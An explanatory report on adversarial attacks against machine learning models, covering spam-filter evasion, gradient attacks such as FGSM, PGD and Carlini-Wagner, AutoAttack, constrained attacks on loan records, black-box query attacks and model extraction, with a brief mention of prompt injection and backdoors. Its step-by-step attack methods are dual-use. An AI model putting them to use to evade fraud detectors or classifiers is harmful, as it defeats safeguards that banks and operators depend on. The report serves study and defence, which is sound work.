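# Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Models and the Case for Treating Models as Fragile

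## What is an adversarial attack, and what kinds are there?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of a machine learning model's input, training data or parameters that makes the model produce an output its operators did not intend. For example, a spammer might pad an advertisement with words from ordinary office mail so that a filter lets it through. An attacker might also slip mislabelled files into the data a company will use to train its next malware detector, or hide an instruction in a web page for a language model to read. The study of these attacks and of defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. The field developed around spam filters in the early 2000s and now covers image and speech recognition, malware detection and chatbots.

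### Scores, thresholds and averages

A trained model is a function that takes an input x, written as a list of numbers, and returns one or more scores. The numbers might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, or a 1 or 0 for each word that an email might contain. A rule then turns the scores into a decision. A spam filter compares a single score with a threshold, while an image classifier scores every possible label and picks the one with the highest score.

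The naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind of spam filter in the mid-2000s, shows the arrangement at its simplest. Its score is

score(x) = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each word then adds its own weight, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. If the total exceeds the threshold, the filter blocks the message.

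The weights come from training, in which an algorithm works through labelled examples. Training naive Bayes is little more than counting, while training a neural network means adjusting a very large number of parameters, step by step, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Once the model is in use, its parameters stay fixed until somebody retrains it. An attacker at this stage can change only the model's inputs, which is called evasion. An attacker who gets in earlier can change what the model learns, which is called poisoning.

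Before release, developers usually test a model on labelled examples held back from training and report the share it gets right. This figure estimates the model's average accuracy on further inputs from the same source. It rests on the assumption that the process producing the data is independent of the classifier, which *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) states explicitly and rejects. The assumption fails for spam filters because spammers study the filter and change their messages in response.

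A model's average accuracy can hide weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek built a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter from 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters consist of weights and a threshold, but their weights are chosen by different criteria. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages, but it also had some very large negative weights. On a scale where a total of −1 gets half of the blocked spam past the filter, the single feature most helpful to a spammer was worth −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, against −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter. A spammer who happened to find that feature could get most of the way to −1 with one change, which the accuracy figure does not show.

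The gap between the effects of random and deliberate distortions is more striking with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits and then distorted the digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, on a scale where black to white is 1, made two of the networks misread at most 5% of the digits. Distortions that the researchers had searched for, averaging about 0.06, made the same networks misread all of them. The 100% error rate partly reflects the method, since the researchers searched for changes that cause errors. The more important result is that these changes were about a fifth the size of the random noise.

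### The formal definition

Write f(x) for the label that a model gives to an input x, and y for the correct label. An adversarial example is an input x + δ for which

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y

Here δ is the change the attacker makes, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. Size can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the budget is 8, the attacker may lighten or darken every pixel by up to 8 levels. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, each treated as a list of pixel values. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and an ℓ1 budget tends to produce attacks that change a few pixels a lot.

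Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described the changes as "small but intentionally worst-case", and this intent distinguishes them from noise. The idea has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates it with a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly and a second picture, identical to the human eye, that it mislabels.

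This definition implicitly assumes that y is still the right answer after the change. For photographs, a small ε ensures this. Other domains need other constraints. The distance between two spam emails might be the number of words that differ, but the real limit is that the message must still sell something. Malware must still run after its author has disguised it.

The change can also be larger than the minimum needed to cause an error. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest δ that produces a given error. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, instead set a limit on the size of the change and looked for the input within that limit that the model would misclassify with the most confidence. They did this because an input that only just crosses the threshold is caught again as soon as the operator shifts the threshold a little.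 Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, call the insistence on minimal changes the field's main misconception about evasion. They consider minimal changes a good way to study how sensitive a model is, but argue that a real attacker will change the input as much as the limits allow.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular label t, so the condition becomes f(x + δ) = t. Szegedy and colleagues ran targeted attacks on the image classifier AlexNet and got it to label various photographs "ostrich". Untargeted attacks are easier because the attacker can use whichever wrong label needs the smallest change to the input. The distinction disappears for a model with only two labels. Biggio and Roli call targeted attacks "error-specific" and untargeted ones "error-generic", and keep "targeted" for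 attacks on a particular user or sample.

The definition leads directly to a worst-case counterpart of test accuracy. For n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ,

robust accuracy(ε) = the share of the n inputs for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

When ε = 0, robust accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy, called clean accuracy. As ε grows, it can only fall or stay level. Nobody can try every δ, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. The attack can miss a δ that would have worked, so this count gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

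Testing at a single value of ε can also mislead. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, because the model with better accuracy on clean inputs may be the less accurate one under even a modest attack. When a model writes text and there is no single correct label, researchers tend to report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted.

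### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

It is hard to tell from a budget who could carry out an attack, so researchers also write down a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Biggio and colleagues did this for detectors of malicious PDF files. Their attacker wanted one malicious file to pass as harmless, and could add content to the file but not feasibly remove any. They tested an attacker who knew the detector completely and another who knew only the features it used and the type of classifier, and so had to collect separate data to train a stand-in.

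Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. An attacker who knows all four is making a white-box attack. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, or no access at all, and the cases in between are usually called gray-box. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker usually knows something about the model. For example, anyone attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals.

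Evaluations assume white-box access in order to find the worst case, so that a security claim does not depend on the attacker's ignorance, even though attackers often would not have such access in practice.

An attacker's capability can also be defined by costs instead of a fixed budget. Dalvi and colleagues gave each change a cost and let the spammer alter a message only when the total cost was less than the gain from getting it delivered. This is arguably closer to how spammers behave, since a message altered so much that it no longer sells is not worth sending. However, someone has to put numbers on the costs, which is much harder than computing a distance.

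### The NIST classification

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a classification of attacks built on these distinctions. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), first classifies attacks by the type of system. Predictive systems return a label or a number, and generative systems produce text, images or other content. It then classifies attacks by the stage at which they take place (training or use) and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

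The categories of attacker goals come from computer security. An attack on integrity makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model. Generative systems add a further category, misuse, which covers attacks that bypass a developer's restrictions on harmful requests.

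Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker of a predictive system may have. Four are control of the training data, the model's parameters, its source code and the inputs it receives in use. The fifth is query access, meaning the ability to send inputs and read the answers. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction, and covers attackers who can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. The table describes the main kinds of attack in these terms, somewhat simplified.

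| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | What the attack achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | Control of the input | A wrong output for that input (integrity) |
| Poisoning for availability | Training | Control of some training data, or of parameters | Poor performance across the board (availability) |
| Targeted poisoning | Training | Control of some training data | Wrong outputs for a few chosen inputs (integrity) |
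| Backdoor | Training and use | Control of training data or parameters, and later of an input | A wrong output whenever a chosen trigger appears (integrity) |
| Prompt injection | Use | A place to put text that a language model will read | The model follows the attacker's instruction (any of the goals) |
| Membership inference, data reconstruction | Use | Usually query access | Facts about the training data (privacy) |
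| Model extraction | Use | Query access | Information about the model, or a working imitation (privacy) |
| Energy-latency attack | Use | Query access | Slow or costly service (availability) |

These categories overlap. Model extraction is often a step towards evasion, because an attacker with a good copy of a model can study it at leisure. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, instead sort attacks by the direction of influence between data and models, so poisoning and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a language model's restrictions) both count as data corrupting a model. Their scheme is good for showing how one attack can help another. For example, poisoning can make membership inference easier. The NIST scheme is more useful for working out what an attacker would need.

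Several attacks in the table have goals other than producing a wrong output. In membership inference, the attacker tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training data. A simple method is to check the model's loss on that record. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss suggests that the record was among them. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, confirming that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Data reconstruction goes further and recovers the content of records. The US Census Bureau studied this risk in its own data, and the results prompted it to use differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any published result can reveal about one person, in the 2020 census. Energy-latency attacks use up a model's time and power. All of these attacks can succeed even if every answer the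 model gives is correct, and they need different defenses. Differential privacy, for example, protects the training records but doesn't make a classifier harder to fool. The rest of this report covers attacks that produce wrong answers, because those answers are the danger when a model decides whether to block a payment or stop a car.

### From spam filters to deep networks

Vassilev and colleagues trace early evasion back as far as theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988, but the continuous history starts with spam. At a conference at MIT in 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on the spam filter POPFile. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recalls that when he simply added random words to a spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The second attack also added random words, but used a hidden remote image to detect which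 messages the recipient had opened. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that would get spam past the filter. He considered this attack impractical, and turning off remote images defeats it, but changes guided by feedback had worked far better than blind ones.

In the same year Dalvi and colleagues treated filtering as a game, in which the spammer computes the cheapest set of changes that brings a message under the threshold and the filter's designer prepares for exactly those changes. Their spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that this is rarely true, and studied an attacker who can only submit messages and see the verdict. For filters made of weights and a threshold, they proved that such an attacker can find a message that evades the filter at close to the lowest possible cost, using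 a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. (Where features are simply present or absent and every change costs the same, "close" means within a factor of two.)

Without any feedback, Lowd and Meek got half of the blocked spam past either of the Hotmail filters by adding 150 words or fewer. When they could send test messages, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made matters worse for the spammer, apparently because so much spam already contained them. Frequent retraining of the filter helped the defender.

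*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) set out a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems in general, along with possible defences. Later threat models build on this taxonomy.

This work mostly concerned linear models, in which each feature adds its own weight to the score, and for some years it seemed possible that more complicated models would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that the most aggressive evasion they could think of had worked on only 0.025% of malicious PDF files against a nonlinear classifier. They suspected that the nonlinearity protected it. Biggio and Roli attribute the result to the attack, which suited linear classifiers but was too simple for others. Biggio and colleagues, now including Šrndić and Laskov, followed the gradient of the classifier's score, the direction in which the score changes fastest, and easily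 evaded nonlinear detectors, including neural networks.

Szegedy and colleagues arrived at much the same method that year while trying to understand what deep networks learn. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network classify it as something else. The changes they found were almost invisible, although according to Biggio and Roli they had expected to see the background or the shape of the object change. They named the altered images "adversarial examples" and reported that many of them also fooled networks trained separately on different data, a tendency now called transfer.

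Many later papers date the field from this discovery. Biggio and Roli regard that as a mistake that led people to rediscover things already known from work on spam and malware. Still, research grew rapidly after the discovery. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures and related questions in the two years before their survey. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning as a whole posted between 2021 and July 2024.

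## How does an attacker find a change that flips the output?

The evasion attacks published in 2013 by Biggio et al. and Szegedy et al. both rely on the gradient, which is also used to train neural networks. In training, the gradient lists how much the loss would change with a tiny increase in each parameter, and each parameter is then moved slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The same calculation, called backpropagation, can also give the response of the loss to a tiny increase in each input value. An attacker with white-box access keeps the parameters fixed and moves the input instead, in the direction that raises the loss:

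training: θ ← θ − η ∇θ L(θ, x, y)

attack: x ← x + η ∇x L(θ, x, y)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for a small step size. For a photograph, the gradient ∇x L contains one number per pixel value, positive where brightening the pixel raises the loss and negative where darkening it does. The attacker doesn't need to know what any part of the picture shows.

### A linear example

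A linear model, such as an early spam filter, adds up weighted features and accepts an input if the score is above 0. Suppose the model has 10,000 features, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and a certain input scores +4. The attacker may change each feature by at most ε = 0.01.

For a linear model, the gradient of the score is simply the list of weights. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every feature that has a positive weight by 0.01 and increases every feature that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each of these changes lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, but there are 10,000 of them:

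total shift = ε × Σ|wᵢ| = 0.01 × 500 = 5

The score falls from +4 to −1 and the decision flips. (A budget of 0.008 would have brought it exactly to the threshold.)

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each feature goes up or down by 0.01. About half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The standard deviation of what is left is

√10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.05

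The score typically ends up between 3.95 and 4.05. A random change would have to shift it by 80 standard deviations to flip the decision, which in practice never happens.

With n features and weights of size m, the deliberate change shifts the score by εmn and the random one by about εm√n. The deliberate shift is therefore about √n times larger, which here is 100 times. Both changes move every feature by exactly 0.01, so they are the same size by any of the usual distance measures and differ only in their signs. If the weights are unequal in size, the ratio is Σ|wᵢ| / √(Σwᵢ²), which is always smaller than √n. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the ratio could still be as high as 388.

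Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white raised the error rate to 99%. They argued that deep networks are fragile because these networks also behave almost linearly, but this is one of several competing explanations.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

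Goodfellow and colleagues turned the linear argument into an attack on deep networks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y))

The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the number is 0), so each pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. The attacker can use the full budget on every pixel because an ℓ∞ budget limits only the largest change. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the target label t and subtracts instead of adding, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out. Either version needs only one gradient calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had needed a series of optimisations for each image.

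The best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the network labelled it "gibbon". With a much larger ε, the method also made a network misclassify 87% of the altered images from the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The network's average confidence in the wrong labels was 97%.

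However, the gradient describes the loss only near the original image. A deep network is not exactly linear, so the best direction may have changed by the end of a full-sized step. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. When they chose the target label at random, FGSM made the network output it for only 2% of the photographs, even though they searched over values of ε. Taking many small steps succeeded for 99%.

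### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The usual multi-step attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). (The name comes from optimisation, where the convention is to minimise. The attacker is climbing.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard choice. For an ℓ∞ budget, it works like this:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
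2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any pixel value is now more than ε from its original value, set it back to the limit. Do the same for values outside the valid range.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, each round is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇x L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

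where Π is the projection, meaning the correction in step 4. Mądry and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with ε = 8 and α = 2, on the 0 to 255 scale, for up to 20 rounds. Suppose that a pixel value of 100 has climbed to 108. Another step up would take it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign because other pixels have moved, the value can come back down to 106, a correction that FGSM has no chance to make.

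A search like this can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even if a point with higher loss exists elsewhere. To find out how serious this problem is, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few images. The runs ended at many different points, but the final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but accepted that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. Their experiments covered only networks they had trained, and PGD later failed badly on some others.

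### The search for the smallest change

PGD looks for an error within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner wanted to know how close the nearest error is, so they made the size of the change part of what the search minimises:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

The function f is positive as long as some other label scores higher than the target t, and zero once t has caught up:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), 0 )

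Zᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the search stays too close to the original image to reach the target label, and if c is too large, it changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works by repeatedly narrowing the range, running a full optimisation for each value they try. Afterwards they round the pixels to whole brightness levels, which can erase a change this small.

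"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compared seven versions of f, the function that measures how close a change is to flipping the output. The worst was the cross-entropy loss, which most earlier attacks had used. The best version found changes about a third as large. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is tiny near an image that the network classifies confidently and then grows very quickly, so no single value of c, the weight on f, suits the whole search.

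The finished attack found an adversarial example for every image tested. Under the ℓ0 distance (the number of pixels changed) and the ℓ2 distance, its changes were two to ten times smaller than the best previously published. On ImageNet, an ℓ∞ version caused untargeted errors with a largest change to any pixel that averaged 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, about one brightness level out of 255. No attack took more than a few minutes per image.

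Carlini and Wagner also showed how easily a failed search can be mistaken for evidence that a model is robust. Defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network on its own outputs, had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded every time. Distillation had made the network's raw scores roughly 100 times larger, which pushed the probability of the chosen label so close to 1 that the computer rounded the gradient of the loss to zero. The earlier attacks needed that gradient to guide their search, so they failed even though adversarial examples still existed.

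### AutoAttack, the standard test

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the same problem in many published defences. The usual test was PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and its result depended on a step size that somebody had to choose. They built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings:

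- APGD with the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and resumes from the best point found so far.
- APGD with a new loss that divides the gap between the top scores by another gap between scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so inflated scores no longer hide the gradient. The attack aims in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
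- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients at all, so it can still work where gradients are useless.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail. Several attacks are needed because a network that resists one may fail against another. On one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3%, the full set of attacks left 40.2% of images correctly classified. APGD with the cross-entropy loss alone left 79.7%, which would have made the defence look nearly perfect.

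Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defence papers, not counting defences that use randomness. For all but one network, robust accuracy (the share of inputs classified correctly under attack) was lower than the original paper had reported. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. One network's robust accuracy on handwritten digits fell from a reported 64% to zero.

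AutoAttack became the standard test largely because it has nothing to tune, so researchers testing a new defence can't weaken the attack by accident, and results from different papers are comparable. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses it to score models. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum, since an attack designed for a particular defence may find errors that AutoAttack misses.

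An attack can make an ordinary network with no defence misclassify every image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a WideResNet-28-10, a common type of image classifier, has a clean accuracy of 94.78% on CIFAR-10 and a robust accuracy of 0% at ε = 8/255. An attack normally gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, but this 0% is exact because the network gets an actual image wrong in every case.

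This is the same budget of 8 brightness levels, written as a fraction because researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the range in either direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. With 17 options for each number, there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images within the budget (slightly fewer if some values are near 0 or 255). That is too many to try, but following the gradient leads to a harmful one in a few dozen steps.

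### Loan applications and other records

Almost any small change to the pixels of a photograph produces another valid photograph, but a small change to a record that a bank or insurer feeds to its model can produce one that an applicant could never submit. A gradient step might change the number of previous loans from 2 to 2.3, make an applicant 60% homeowner and 40% tenant, or alter a credit history that the applicant cannot edit.

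Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, state the attacker's task for records as follows:

find δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y, x + δ satisfies every constraint in T, and Cost(δ) ≤ B

The set T contains rules about the values each field can take and the relations between fields, and B is the most the attacker will spend. The attack adapts PGD to these rules. The step size for each numerical field is proportional to that field's range, so that income in dollars and age in years move at comparable rates. After each step, the attack rounds whole-number fields. For a categorical field, it adds up the gradients from all the steps so far and switches to the category they favour most. It also limits the total change in each numerical field to a set fraction of that field's range, which was 1/30 in the main experiments. If incomes ran from 0 to $300,000, the attacker could change the stated income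 by up to $10,000.

This limits the size of each change but not the number of fields changed, and each altered field may require the attacker to forge another document. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore repeat the attack, each time freezing the field that contributed least, until the attack no longer works. Finally, a logic solver adjusts the record so that its fields satisfy relations the researchers extracted from real data. The size and number of changes serve as a proxy for how difficult the attack would be in practice. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) takes an approach closer to Carlini and Wagner's, minimising the size of the change plus a penalty for each broken rule.

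Many studies leave out some of these rules. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies. Of these, 33 accounted for which fields an attacker can change, 38 for the values a field can take, and 28 for relations between fields. Only 13 accounted for all three.

How much the rules protect a model depends heavily on whether the attack accounts for them from the start. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FraudBench*, using data from Lending Club, a US lending company, and a small neural network that predicts which borrowers will default. They ran PGD-style attacks for ten steps, changing each numerical field by at most 0.1 standard deviations, and counted the altered records that both changed the network's prediction and obeyed all the rules.

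One of the rules ties the monthly instalment to the amount borrowed, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = amount × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,500 without changing the instalment, the record is impossible. When Zeng and colleagues ran an ordinary attack and then discarded the invalid records, an average of 3.7 successful ones remained. When the attack recalculated the instalment after every step (to $315.54 in this example), there were 2,071. The count rose to 2,832.3 when they also prevented the attack from changing fields that a borrower can't influence, such as credit bureau records, but still let it change those that a borrower can, such as the amount, term, purpose and stated income.

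Freezing the fields outside the borrower's control increased the number of valid successes but barely changed the total number of flipped predictions. With the instalment repair alone, 73% of the successful records were valid, which implies about 2,830 successes in total. The freeze made the rest valid too, probably because the attack could no longer create contradictions within the credit history, such as more open accounts than accounts in total. The network relied so heavily on the fields the borrower controls that the attacker had little need for the others.

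A set of online card payments gave the opposite result. Keeping categories valid during the attack raised the count from 0 to 93.7, but freezing the fields the attacker couldn't control cut it to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on how much the fields a model relies on overlap with those an attacker can change, and a bank can check this overlap for its own model.

The loan figures don't show whether the fraud would pay, because the budget is in standard deviations rather than money. The count covers any changed prediction, so it may include good borrowers whose altered records make them look risky, which no applicant would want. The network was also weak before the attack. It scored 0.31 on a measure of how well it ranked risky loans, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would score about 0.20. After the attack, it scored 0.11.

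Many fraud detection systems use decision trees instead of neural networks. A tree's output jumps when a field crosses a threshold and stays constant between thresholds, so there is no useful gradient. For these models, Zeng and colleagues had to use attacks that use only the model's outputs.

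## Can attacks work without access to the model, and on physical objects?

Attackers who could see only a model's outputs have fooled image classifiers run by Amazon and Google, and printed stickers have fooled networks when viewed through a camera. But commercial cars have proved much harder to fool than laboratory results suggested.

A black-box attacker can't compute the gradient, because that requires the model's parameters. The attacker can instead build a substitute model and attack that, estimate the gradient from the scores the remote model returns, or, if it returns only a label, search along the boundary where the label changes. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, calls these methods transfer-based, score-based and decision-based.

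### Transfer from a substitute model

Adversarial examples often transfer between networks trained for the same task, apparently because the networks' gradients point in similar directions. An attacker with a good substitute can therefore run FGSM or PGD on the substitute and send the result to the remote model. Training a substitute normally takes a large labelled dataset. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, avoided this by making the remote model do the labelling:

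1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Send them to the remote model and record its labels.
3. Train the substitute on the labelled inputs.
4. From each input, take a small step in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the recorded label. This gives a new input.
5. Add the new inputs to the collection and return to step 2.

The new inputs lie where the substitute's output is changing, which is where the substitute most needs correcting. When Papernot and colleagues sent random noise as queries instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

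Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images grow to 100 × 2⁶ = 6,400 after six rounds. The remote model was a digit classifier, 94.97% accurate, that the online service MetaMind had trained automatically. Papernot and colleagues drew their 100 starting digits on a laptop trackpad, and the resulting substitute was only 67% accurate. Even so, 78.72% of the adversarial examples made using it fooled MetaMind's classifier. Starting from 150 images from a standard test set raised this to 84.24%. The attack can work with an inaccurate substitute as long as the substitute's labels change in roughly the same places as the remote model's.

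These attacks could make large changes, shifting each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white. The same method fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon with 96.19% of the altered inputs and those hosted by Google with 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that labels for 800 inputs were enough to carry out the attack. The researchers had set up the classifiers on their own accounts.

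### Estimating the gradient from scores

Transfer is less dependable when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used no substitute model and instead estimated the remote model's gradient by querying it. The simplest way is to change one pixel value slightly, record how much the score changes, and repeat for every other value. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this would take about 150,000 queries for a single gradient.

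Ilyas and colleagues change all the pixels at once, in a random direction u, and query the model on either side of the image:

g = (1 / 2nσ) Σᵢ [P(t | x + σuᵢ) − P(t | x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

Here P(t | x) is the score for the target label t, σ is the size of the change and n is the number of random directions. Each direction's weight in the sum is positive if it raises the score and negative if it lowers it. A single random direction gives very little information about the gradient, but the weighted average of many directions points roughly along it. The attack then continues as ordinary PGD, with g in place of the true gradient.

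Many services return only the top few labels. In that case, the attacker starts with a photograph that already has the wanted label, such as a picture of a dog, and gradually changes it to look more like the photograph they want misclassified, while keeping "dog" among the labels returned. Ilyas and colleagues used this method for a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial product with thousands of labels and scores that are hard to interpret.

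They also found a way to attack a model that returns no scores. They add random noise to many copies of the image and count how many keep the wanted label. The count serves as a rough score, but each estimate takes many queries.

### Following the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's label changes. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to search along it using labels alone:

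1. Start with any image that the model gives a wrong label for the attacker's purpose. A photograph of something else will do.
2. Move it towards the original photograph, repeatedly halving the interval in which the label changes, until it sits almost exactly on the boundary.
3. Make many small random changes to it and record whether each one leaves the label wrong.
4. Average the changes, counting those that leave the label wrong as +1 and the others as −1. The average points away from the boundary, into the region of wrong labels.
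5. Take a step in that direction and return to step 2.

Step 3 has to happen at the boundary, because further away all the small changes would give the same label and the average would be meaningless. The earlier Boundary Attack took random steps and discarded those that restored the correct label, even though those steps also show where the boundary lies.

More queries let the attacker make a smaller change. On an ImageNet network, the label-only attack in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) used about 71,100 queries to find changes with an average ℓ2 size of 6.98. With about 237,300 queries, the average fell to 3.11, which is 60% larger than the 1.94 that Carlini and Wagner's attack achieved with full access to the model. The label-only method needs no gradient, so it also works on decision trees.

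The table gives query counts for several kinds of access. The tasks differ, so only the three rows from Ilyas and colleagues are directly comparable.

| What the attacker sees | Source | Goal | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, used to train a substitute | Papernot and colleagues | Any wrong label, handwritten digits | 6,400 in total | 78.72% |
| All scores | Ilyas and colleagues | A chosen label, ImageNet | 11,550 per image (median) | 99.2% |
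| The top label and its score | Ilyas and colleagues | A chosen label, ImageNet | 49,624 per image (median) | 93.6% |
| The top label only | Ilyas and colleagues | A chosen label, ImageNet | 2.7 million per image (median) | 90% |

In 2018 the image service Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, a median attack would cost about $22 if the attacker could see the scores for all labels, and about $6,500 if the attacker could see only labels. Google's service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, so the 2.7 million requests needed for the labels-only attack would take 25 hours. As Chen and colleagues point out, an operator may also notice a customer sending large numbers of nearly identical images.

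Hiding the scores therefore forces an attacker to make more queries but doesn't prevent the attack, and newer attacks need fewer queries. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) used a substitute model to guide a label-only search. When limited to as few as 100 or 250 queries, this attack succeeded about five times as often as the methods it was compared with.

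### Model extraction

Training a substitute from a model's answers is a form of model extraction. It turns black-box access into approximate white-box access, because the attacker can compute the substitute's gradients and test attacks on it without the operator seeing. The attacker also queries the original model only to train the substitute, and can then use it to craft attacks on many images. Papernot and colleagues attacked 10,000 digits with each of their substitutes, whereas a score-based attack needs new queries for every image.

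An inaccurate copy of a model can be enough for evasion, as the 67% substitute shows, though someone who wants to sell a stolen model needs an accurate one. Gupta and Passerone also describe extraction without queries, where the attacker infers a network's structure or parameters from the timing or power consumption of the chip that runs it. They regard these methods mainly as preparation that makes later attacks easier, and note that an attacker can reuse one extracted model against many vehicles.

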